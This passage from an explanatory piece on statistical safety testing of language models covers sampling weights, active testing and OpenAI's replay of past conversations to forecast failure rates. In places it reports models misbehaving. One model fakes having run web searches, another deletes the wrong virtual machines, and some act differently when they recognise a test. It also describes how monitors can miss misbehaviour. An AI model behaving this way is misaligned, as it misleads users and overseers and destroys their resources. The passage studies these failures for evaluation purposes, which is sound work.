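She can correct the figure because she knows each prompt's chance of selection. A high-risk prompt had a chance of 400 in 1,000, so each one she tested stands for 2.5 prompts. A low-risk prompt had a chance of 100 in 9,000, so each one stands for 90. Her 80 high-risk failures and one low-risk failure therefore represent 80 × 2.5 + 1 × 90 = 290 failures, which restores the true rate of 2.9%. In general:

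estimated failure rate = (sum of 1 / chance of selection, over all failures found) / (prompts in the pool)

Statisticians call this the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. It is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many samples, even if the predictor is worthless. A bad predictor only makes it less precise. But the tester has to pick prompts at random within each group. If she had chosen the 100 low-risk prompts that looked most suspicious, a weight of 90 would be wrong.

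The standard error, roughly the typical distance between an estimate and the true rate, is 0.92 percentage points for this plan:

√(0.1² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 400 + 0.9² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 100) = 0.0092

If she had drawn 500 prompts at random from the whole pool, she would have found only about 15 failures, but her standard error would have been smaller, at 0.75 points. Her own plan is less precise because it includes only 100 low-risk tests, which contribute 95% of the estimate's variance. In about 37% of samples, those 100 tests find no failures, and the estimate is then about 2.0%. One low-risk failure raises it to 2.9%, and two raise it to 3.8%.

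### Finding and measuring need different plans

To measure the overall rate as precisely as possible, she should use Neyman allocation, which gives each group a number of tests proportional to

group size × √(failure rate × (1 − failure rate))

The square root measures how much results vary within the group. The high-risk group gets 1,000 × 0.4 = 400 shares and the low-risk group gets 9,000 × 0.0995 = 895 shares, so she should run 154 high-risk tests and 346 low-risk ones. The table compares this split with other ways of dividing the 500 tests.

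| Plan | High-risk tests | Low-risk tests | Failures found | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk only | 500 | 0 | 100 | No estimate possible |
| Mostly high-risk | 400 | 100 | 81 | 0.92 points |
| In proportion to expected failures | 345 | 155 | 71 | 0.75 points |
| Random | about 50 | about 450 | 15 | 0.75 points |
| Neyman allocation | 154 | 346 | 34 | 0.58 points |

The plan that finds the most failures can't measure the overall rate, while the one that measures it best finds about a third as many failures. Dividing the tests in proportion to expected failures is a good compromise. Here it finds almost five times as many failures as a random sample and measures the overall rate exactly as precisely. That equal precision holds for any pass-or-fail test when the predicted rates are right.

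If the predicted rates are wrong, the plans with few low-risk tests lose the most precision. For example, if the low-risk prompts actually fail 3% of the time, the standard error is 1.55 points for the mostly high-risk plan and 1.25 for the compromise, compared with 0.95 for a random sample and 0.89 for the Neyman split.

Neyman allocation also needs a strong predictor to reduce the number of tests by much. In the example, where the high-risk group has a lift of 6.9, it takes about 300 tests to match the precision of 500 random ones, or 40% fewer. With a lift of 2.5, close to the best AIR-Bench result, it would take only about 4% fewer. A predictor can therefore be very useful for finding failures but barely reduce the number of tests needed to measure how common they are.

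The same conflict arose with image classifiers. *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) describes two earlier methods. One chooses tests that resemble the whole dataset and gives more precise estimates. The other, from *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021), exposes more failures. It uses those already found to look for more, then corrects its estimate for this selection.

### Active testing

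Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, let the chance of selection differ for every input and change as results come in. They had classifiers in mind, for which the main cost is labelling each input with the right answer. Their method needs a surrogate, a second model that predicts those answers, and repeats these steps:

1. Use the surrogate to estimate the tested model's loss on every unlabelled input. Loss is a measure of error, such as 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass.
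2. Draw the next input at random, with a chance proportional to its estimated loss.
3. Label that input and record the actual loss.
4. Retrain the surrogate with the new label.

Their estimator, called LURE, is a weighted average of the recorded losses:

estimate = (1/M) × sum of (v × loss)

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

Here N is the size of the pool, M is the number of tests, m is a test's place in the sequence, and q is the probability, at that point, of choosing the input that was tested. If all the remaining inputs are equally likely to be chosen, every weight is 1 and the estimate is an ordinary average. If the tester with 10,000 prompts instead has an 80% chance of drawing her first test from the high-risk group, that test gets a weight of 0.17 if the prompt is high-risk and 4.3 if it is low-risk. Like the weights of 2.5 and 90 above, these correct for uneven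 sampling, but they average 1 and allow for the pool shrinking as she tests.

Kossen and colleagues needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling to reach the same precision on two simpler image datasets, and about half as many on a harder one with 100 classes. When they selected uncertain inputs but left out the weights, the estimate clearly overstated the model's error.

The choice of surrogate mattered a great deal. In one experiment, using the tested model's own uncertainty to choose inputs did worse than choosing at random, because the model was sometimes confidently wrong. The best surrogate in that experiment was a random forest, a much simpler kind of model. It made different mistakes from the tested model, so it exposed errors that the tested model's own uncertainty did not reveal.

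For pass-or-fail results, drawing tests in proportion to expected loss is the compromise plan in the table, which shouldn't beat random sampling on average. Kossen and colleagues report savings for accuracy too, but they compare median errors. The median is barely affected by the occasional run in which one heavily weighted failure throws the estimate far off, and this may explain part of the saving. In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) recommend a rule that amounts to drawing tests in proportion to the square root of the failure probability. In the example, this would give 166 high-risk tests and 334 low-risk ones, which is nearly the Neyman split.

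### Active testing on language models

Retraining a surrogate after every label takes a lot of compute when the surrogate is a language model. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) instead gave the surrogate a few labelled examples in its prompt and never updated it. The surrogate could also be much smaller than the tested model; they used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters to choose tests for the version with 70 billion. In one experiment they chose inputs using only the surrogate's uncertainty, so they had to run the large model only on those inputs.

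They tested this on four text-classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, with up to 400 labels. Compared with random sampling, the method reduced error by a median of 32%, and typically by 25% to 50%. If that is squared error, which they say they use, random sampling would need about 47% more labels to match a 32% reduction.

The method failed in one case, when the 70-billion-parameter model was used to guide its own testing on film reviews. Berrada and colleagues traced the failure to wrong labels in the dataset. Of the 45 reviews on which the model did worst, 75% were mislabeled, and removing the reviews with high losses solved the problem. In safety testing, a judge that mislabels responses can cause the same problem. In the example, one false alarm among the low-risk tests counts as 90 failures and raises the estimated rate by 0.9 percentage points. It would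 be worth having a person check every failure the judge reports in that group.

*AcTracer* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses the tested model's internal activity in place of a surrogate. It records the activity just before the model starts its answer and groups prompts that produce similar patterns. It then draws each new test from the group where another result should reduce the uncertainty most. Within that group, it picks the prompt that brings the tested prompts' confidence scores closest to those of the whole group.

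AcTracer gave more accurate estimates than all five other methods in 26 of 32 comparisons, which covered five models and tasks in knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness and programming. But Huang and colleagues report the area under an error curve instead of the number of labels saved, and their main comparison doesn't include simple random sampling, so it is unclear how many tests the method would save. Three of the six comparisons it lost were on TruthfulQA, the benchmark closest to a safety test. AcTracer also needs access to the model's internals, and because it doesn't pick tests at random within groups, its estimate isn't guaranteed to be unbiased.

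Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, wanted a method that works on models available only through a provider's interface. A small surrogate answers every question ten times. Questions on which all ten answers agree form one group, and the researchers divide the others into four groups by how much the answers vary in meaning. They then split the labels between the groups in proportion to

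group size × (√(p(1 − p)) + 0.75)

where p is the average share of the ten answers that match the most common one. It stands in for the failure rate, which they don't know before testing. They choose questions at random within each group and weight the results by group size.

The added 0.75 protects against a misleading estimate of p. Without it, a group in which the surrogate's answers always agreed would get almost no labels. But it also makes the overall estimate less precise by moving the split closer to the groups' shares of the pool. In the example, it would raise the standard error from 0.58 to 0.66 points, even with the true failure rates in place of p.

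| Benchmark | Labels, random sampling | Labels, Liu and colleagues | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (academic subjects) | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder reasoning) | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench (questions about images) | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

The average saving was 22.9%. Liu and colleagues chose the number of groups and the value 0.75 because they worked best on MMLU-Redux, so the saving there may be slightly too high. The savings also don't count the surrogate's computation. On MMLU-Redux, it generates ten answers to each of 3,000 questions, or 30,000 answers, to save 56 labels. That is worthwhile if an expert has to write each label, but not if an automatic judge can do it.

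Liu and colleagues also tried LURE with two measures of the surrogate's uncertainty, and neither version beat random sampling. When the surrogate assigns high confidence to an answer that the tested model gets wrong, LURE gives that failure a very large weight. Grouping limits this problem because every question in a group has the same weight. Berrada and colleagues had found LURE effective, but they used classification tasks and median errors. Liu and colleagues used mean errors, which include the occasional very bad estimate.

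Ashouritaklimi and colleagues add a prediction of the result for every item in the pool, which takes little compute. The tester averages these predictions and corrects that average using the real results from her sample. If the errors in the weighted averages of real and predicted results have a correlation of 0.6, the variance of the estimate can fall by up to 36%. The researchers tested the method on tabular and image data, but a safety tester could try it with an automated judge that takes little compute to read every response and a person who reads a sample.

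These studies all measured errors on questions with known answers, and none estimated how often a language model behaves unsafely. Errors on such questions are usually much more common than unsafe behavior, and the judge is more reliable on them.

### Prompts the predictor overlooks

Weighting works only if every prompt has some chance of being selected. If the tester runs 500 high-risk prompts and no low-risk ones, she has no results from which to estimate the 90 failures in the low-risk group, and the weight for that group, 1/0, is undefined. A tiny chance isn't enough in practice, because a single failure would then have an enormous weight. Kossen and colleagues therefore set a minimum chance for every input. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues make a small share of the draws completely random.

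Even if she tests some low-risk prompts and finds no failures, their failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, where n is the number of independent tests. This bound, called the rule of three, comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p, the highest failure rate that would still produce no failures 5% of the time. After 100 low-risk tests without a failure, a rate of about 3% is still possible. That would mean 270 failures among the 9,000 low-risk prompts, more than in the whole high-risk group. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes 300 tests without a failure, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes 3,000.

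The usual standard error doesn't include this uncertainty. When no low-risk test fails, the formula treats the low-risk failure rate as zero, so she would report an overall rate of 2.0% with a standard error of 0.2 points. The true rate of 2.9% is far outside that range. Berrada and colleagues estimate the error of a single run by resampling its weighted results, but resampling can't reveal a kind of failure that never appeared in the run. She should use the rule of three to set an upper limit for any group with no observed failures.

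She should also keep a random reserve, a fixed part of the budget for prompts chosen regardless of score. Tests of high-scoring prompts can reveal the predictor's false alarms but not the failures it misses. Suppose the predictor was trained on English prompts and gives low scores to 270 prompts in another language, all of which fail. If the reserve includes 100 low-scoring prompts, she has a 95% chance of finding at least one of these failures. A second predictor might catch them too, but it would miss others. Only random selection gives her a known chance of finding failures that every predictor misses.

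*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes how the US tax authority, the IRS, similarly audits a random sample of roughly 15,000 tax returns a year and separately audits returns whose filers seem likely to owe more. The IRS uses only the random audits to estimate how much tax individuals fail to report, and it also trains one of its main risk models on them.

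Henderson and colleagues used past tax audits to simulate auditing only the returns with the highest predicted underpayment, then estimated total underpayment with a model trained on those audits. The estimates were substantially biased, and adding even a few random audits greatly reduced the bias. The researchers also designed a method that chooses riskier returns more often but gives every return some chance of being audited. This method recovered about as much tax and gave unbiased estimates, though they varied more from sample to sample. A safety tester who trains her predictor only on tests selected by that predictor should expect biased estimates too.

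Even tests drawn at random from the pool can only be used to estimate the failure rate within that pool. Finding out whether the pool resembles what users send requires comparing it with production data.

### Designing a validation study

A validation study should show whether a tester finds more failures with the predictor than she could without it at the same cost. With the pool of 10,000 prompts, it could run as follows:

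1. Before any testing, fix the ranking, the failure criterion, the number of responses per prompt, the budget and the measure of success, and deposit a dated copy with someone outside the team.
2. Select the 400 prompts the predictor ranks highest, the 400 that a simple method ranks highest, and 400 at random from the whole pool.
3. Run them all under the same configuration, shuffle the responses together, and remove the scores before the judge sees them.
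4. Compare the number of failures in the three sets, and use the random set to estimate the overall rate.
5. Without refitting the predictor, repeat the comparison on families of prompts it has never seen and then on a changed configuration.

If the predictor works at all, it should easily beat the random set, since it would find about 80 failures compared with about 12. The simple method is harder to beat. It could be choosing prompts by their similarity to earlier failures, which did nearly as well as the full predictor on AIR-Bench. If the simple method finds 60 failures, the predictor's lead is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The study might need more than 400 prompts per set to show whether the predictor is better, though prompts that both methods choose make the comparison more precise.

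New prompts from familiar families are a weak test of how well a predictor works on new families. Researchers should keep whole families out of the training data, such as all prompts about fraud or all prompts in one language, as Broadwater and Broadwater did with AIR-Bench's categories. They should also account for the number of families when calculating uncertainty, since 1,000 prompts from five families provide much less evidence about new families than 1,000 unrelated prompts. If the configuration changes, they need a new random set of prompts, because a new safety filter could change the overall failure rate as well as the risk ranking.

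The judge should not know the predictor's scores, because someone who expects a failure may judge the response more strictly. The judge should also be different from the one the predictor learned from, so that the predictor isn't rewarded for learning that judge's mistakes. Preferably, a person should judge at least a sample of the results.

Finally, the comparison should include the resources the predictor requires, starting with its training tests. If the tester ran 1,000 random tests to train it before choosing her 500, the fair alternative is 1,500 random tests, which would find about 44 failures. Her two rounds together would find about 110, so the predictor would still be worthwhile. With the weaker lift of 2.5, the training round would find about 29 failures and the 500 tests of high-risk prompts about 36, for a total of 65. That is still more than 44, but the advantage could disappear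 once she includes the resources needed to build the predictor and score 10,000 prompts.

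## Checking pre-release predictions against real use

A developer whose models already have users can use their conversations with earlier models as realistic test prompts. In a method called deployment simulation, OpenAI replays past conversations with a new model before release, counts the failures, and compares the counts with those in real use after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026).

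### How the replay works

1. **Sample.** Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest. Software removes account identifiers and personal details.
2. **Regenerate.** Have the new model write the next reply.
3. **Audit.** Search the replies automatically for kinds of failure that nobody is tracking yet.
4. **Label and count.** Have a judge, here GPT-5, label each reply for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven are harmful content, such as harassment. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as claiming to have finished a task. The share of replies with each label is the forecast.
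5. **Check.** After release, run the same judge on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose the judge labels 50 of 200,000 replayed replies as harassment, which gives a forecast of 25 per 100,000. If the real rate turns out to be 40 per 100,000, the error factor is 40/25, or 1.6. The larger rate is always divided by the smaller, so a forecast of 64 per 100,000 would have the same error factor.

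The sample covers only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excludes temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and software that calls the models directly. People planning serious misuse may well prefer some of these.

### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, 15 of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the real rate, and the worst was off by a factor of 21.

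Failure rates often change little from one model to the next, so a forecast of no change can be fairly accurate. Judging from the published figures, using GPT-5.2's real rates as the forecast for GPT-5.4 would have given a median error factor of about 1.5, similar to replay's. Replay was more accurate than this no-change forecast in 11 of 20 categories, and Williams and colleagues found no overall advantage in a statistical test (p = 0.66). Replay was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9, but a developer doesn't know before release which categories will change that much.

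Williams and colleagues publicly registered their forecasts and statistical tests, which made it harder for them to choose a flattering measure later. They filed the first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had seen the results. The GPT-5.4 figures here come from the second set. The first set, the only one filed before release, did not significantly beat either the no-change forecast or a forecast based on deliberately difficult prompts.

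### Replay compared with difficult prompts

OpenAI also tests its models on a risk-selected set called Challenging Prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on these prompts don't represent average traffic. Developers still compare such scores between models, so it matters whether a worse score means more failures in real use.

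The difficult prompts cover nine of the harmful-content categories. Across three releases, that gives 27 chances to predict whether a failure would become more or less common.

| Change in the real failure rate | Replay right | Difficult prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of at least 1.5 | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |

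The widely quoted 92% applies only to large changes in these nine categories. The summary at the top of The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* omits this condition. When Williams and colleagues included all the tracked categories, replay was correct for about 84% of the large changes. A developer would also want to know how often a forecast of a large change is right. In the published table, replay forecast a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in about 12 cases and got the direction right in 10.

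Forecasts based on the difficult prompts were wrong for six large changes. Three of those were for extremism, where no model failed any of the prompts, so the scores tied at zero and each tie counted as a wrong forecast. Without extremism, forecasts based on replay were right for 9 of 10 large changes and those based on the difficult prompts for 7 of 10, a difference that could easily be chance.

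Williams and colleagues forecast actual rates from the difficult prompts by fitting a line for each category that related three earlier models' scores to their real failure rates. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Failures on difficult prompts | Real rate | Replay forecast | Difficult-prompt forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 |
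| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 11.5 | 12.1 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | 7.9 | 6.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 15.9 | 23.7 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

Replay predicted more accurately than the difficult prompts in six of the nine categories. The difference was just significant (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues don't treat it as confirmed because they had corrected a mistake in the difficult-prompt forecasts after seeing the results. The two methods had similar errors in most categories, with median error factors of about 1.5 for replay and 1.9 for the difficult prompts. The two very large errors from the difficult prompts, by factors of about 16 and 46, were in the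 categories where GPT-5.4 failed none of those prompts.

The difficult prompts correctly predicted the direction of change for hate, harassment and sexual content involving minors at all three releases. They also find failures in far fewer conversations than replay does. For harassment, 100 difficult prompts produced about 21 failures, while replay would need about 33,000 ordinary conversations to produce as many.

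The forecasting method made little difference to which categories would be tested first. Both forecasts put the same four categories at the top, and those four also had the highest real rates for GPT-5.2. Ranking by the raw scores on difficult prompts would have put violence second, although it was the fifth most common failure in real use.

### Why the difficult prompts forecast poorly

The main problem is that OpenAI chose these prompts because earlier models had failed on them, which distorts the failure rate in each category by a different amount. GPT-5.4's failure rate on the difficult prompts was about 60 times its rate in real use for sexual content and about 1,200 times for violence. An outsider can't correct this by reweighting, because OpenAI doesn't report each prompt's chance of selection. The fitted lines were a substitute for that correction, but three earlier models give very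 few points for fitting a line.

A fixed set of known failures also stops being informative once models pass it. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the failure rate on the difficult prompts for non-violent wrongdoing fell from 7.7% to zero, while the rate in real use fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000. The newer model had evidently improved much more on the failures in the set than on those outside it.

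The scores also tended to move together across categories. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, they got worse in all eight categories that had any failures, while the real rates fell in four of them. The prompts may have measured how strict a model is with hard requests in general, which is a weak guide to its failures in any one category. Replay distinguished the categories better at that release, but at the next one it predicted that rates would fall in all nine categories, and they rose in three.

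Finally, a test built from borderline cases can concentrate the judge's mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives a failure rate of 13.2% on the difficult hate prompts, up from 5.7% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI investigated and found that the score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policy allows.

### A failure nobody was testing for

A test set built from known failures is unlikely to reveal a new kind. GPT-5.1 introduced one that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues later simulated GPT-5.1's release by having it write new replies to older conversations, and their automated audit found this behaviour. No existing test had covered it, but because GPT-5.1 wrote the replies, the audit could find it even if no earlier model had shown it.

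This result is encouraging, but it covers only one failure, which was fairly common and which the team already knew about. The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of failure. Williams and colleagues conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, assuming that the audit detects anything that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations.

Finding the failure was also easier than forecasting its rate. Replay predicted that calculator hacking would fall from 11.0 per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.2 to 1.7 in GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this, the 21-fold error, mainly to differences between the simulation and the real system. OpenAI reports no calculator hacking in the simulation in its system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model. The company had changed the simulation substantially by then, but after such a large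 underestimate, it would be worth checking that result against real use.

### Whether the model can tell it is being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) say in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already affected the results of alignment tests. To see whether replay avoids the problem, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read transcripts of its own behaviour and classify each as real use or a test. They also searched its written reasoning, or chain of thought, for signs that it had thought about being tested or overseen.

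| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions being tested | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |

Replayed conversations look almost the same as real ones by these measures. The 26.8% rate is less typical than it appears, because it comes mostly from one large test about sabotaging safety research, where the rate was 43.7%. In 8 of the 15 scheming tests, the model never mentioned being tested. A model may also recognise a transcript when asked without that recognition changing its behaviour.

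Williams and colleagues did not include the Challenging Prompts in this comparison. Those prompts come from real conversations, and OpenAI says that its tests drawn from real traffic don't have this problem. If so, the Challenging Prompts' poor forecasts aren't explained by the model recognizing that it is being tested, and a tester could choose real conversations based on their risk without making the test easier for the model to recognize.

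### Coding agents with simulated tools

Replaying a coding agent's work is harder because each step depends on what its tools return. The agent may run hundreds of commands, and letting an unreleased model run them on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model imitate the tools. To make the imitated results realistic, they gave this second model the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services.

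The experiment used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A language model saw the real and simulated versions of each session's final turn and had to pick the real one. Without the extra resources, it mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it were guessing. OpenAI later reported a figure of 42% with GPT-5.6 Sol as both the tested model and the detector, so some differences were still noticeable.

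Realistic replays can still give inaccurate failure rates, but there is some evidence that the rates are roughly right. When GPT-5.4 was used to replay its own sessions, the rates of misbehaviour roughly matched the real ones. Replay also predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severe actions more often than GPT-5.5 had. Severe actions are ones a user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored the model's use inside the company. In one case, the model could not find three virtual machines that a user had asked it to delete, so it ran destructive cleanup on three others.

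The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, produced about half as many high-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in a replay of over 54,000 internal coding tasks, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a summary by the analyst firm Futurum Group. But the monitor that flags misbehaviour has relied on reading a model's reasoning, and OpenAI says that misbehaviour is harder to detect from Astra's reasoning. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

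### Old conversations and unchanged users

Replay relies on future users resembling past ones. To measure the error this causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on both its own conversations and those of GPT-5.2, then compared the results. Both replays used the same model and simulation, so only the conversations differed. The researchers concluded that with a perfect simulation, the largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

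Old conversations were therefore a reasonable guide for this release. They could be a much worse guide to a model with new abilities, because users would start asking for things earlier models couldn't do. Failure rates also changed while a single model was in use, often by more than between models, so it probably helps to use the most recent conversations.

Replay also stops after one reply, so it misses failures that take several exchanges with the new model to develop. A real user might push back, rephrase the request or act on bad advice. Williams and colleagues report that simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve their forecasts in early experiments. However, that result concerns overall rates, and a failure that develops over several turns can be rare but still serious.

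### The developer as its own examiner

OpenAI chose the conversations, ran the replay, supplied the judge and measured the outcome. Because the same judge labels replies before and after release, its mistakes can cancel out. If it misses half of all harassment both times, the forecast can match the measured rate while both are half the true rate. The error factors therefore measure how well replay predicts the judge's labels. People would have to read a sample of replies to find out how well it predicts real failures.

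The judge may also do worst on new kinds of failure. OpenAI tested its monitor for coding agents by removing one category of misbehaviour at a time from its instructions. OpenAI reports that the monitor then rated fewer than half of the severe cases as severe, although it rated 95% of them either severe or one level lower. At the time, human reviewers mainly read the cases rated severe.

Outsiders can run part of the method. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Schwarzer and Niekum also used. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, replaying WildChat correctly identified the one with the higher failure rate, where guessing would give 50%. An outside auditor could use this method to compare models from different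 companies, but would still need each company's data to check the forecasts.

OpenAI acknowledges that it could not fairly compare its forecasts for GPT-5.5 with the model's real failure rates, because it changed the simulation too much after that model. A developer that keeps improving its method could avoid this problem by keeping the old version and running both for one release.

### Failures too rare to appear

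OpenAI says that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies has only a 63% chance of containing at least one failure, and a usable estimate needs more than one. If one reply in 20,000 fails, the sample would contain about ten failures, and the standard error would be about a third of the estimate.

This floor is high for a widely used model. A failure that occurs once in 200,000 messages would occur 5,000 times in every billion, which is far too often if the failure is severe. A tester could try to forecast rarer failures by applying Jones and colleagues' straight-line method to the replayed prompts. OpenAI describes replay as a complement to red-teaming and targeted tests of rare risks.

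### Combining replay with risk-ranked tests

A tester could use a predictor to choose which past conversations to replay. Suppose she has ten million conversations, and ten of them would draw a severe failure from the new model. If she replays 200,000 at random, she has about an 18% chance of finding at least one of the ten. Suppose a predictor that takes little compute to run flags 100,000 conversations as high-risk, including five of the ten. If she replays all of those and 100,000 of the others at random, she will find those five.

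That predictor has a lift of 50, compared with 2.5 on AIR-Bench. A high lift should be easier to reach on ordinary traffic than among AIR-Bench's risky requests, because most conversations are about recipes, homework or code and are unlikely to cause a severe failure.

Her random sample of 100,000 conversations would usually contain none of the other five severe failures. If she found none, the rule of three would let her conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the conversations the predictor didn't flag contain at most about 300. The random sample would still give good estimates of how often common failures occur.

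Replay estimates how often each category of failure occurs in ordinary use, and red-teamers can use those rates to rank the categories by risk. If they find a new category, they can add it to the list that the judge checks in the next replay.

Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions of the method sample riskier conversations more heavily and correct for the oversampling, but they did not test this. OpenAI could test it on data it already has by replaying GPT-5.4 on two equal-sized samples of GPT-5.2 conversations, one random and one weighted towards risk. It could then compare the number of severe failures found in each sample, and the estimated rates, with what happened after release.
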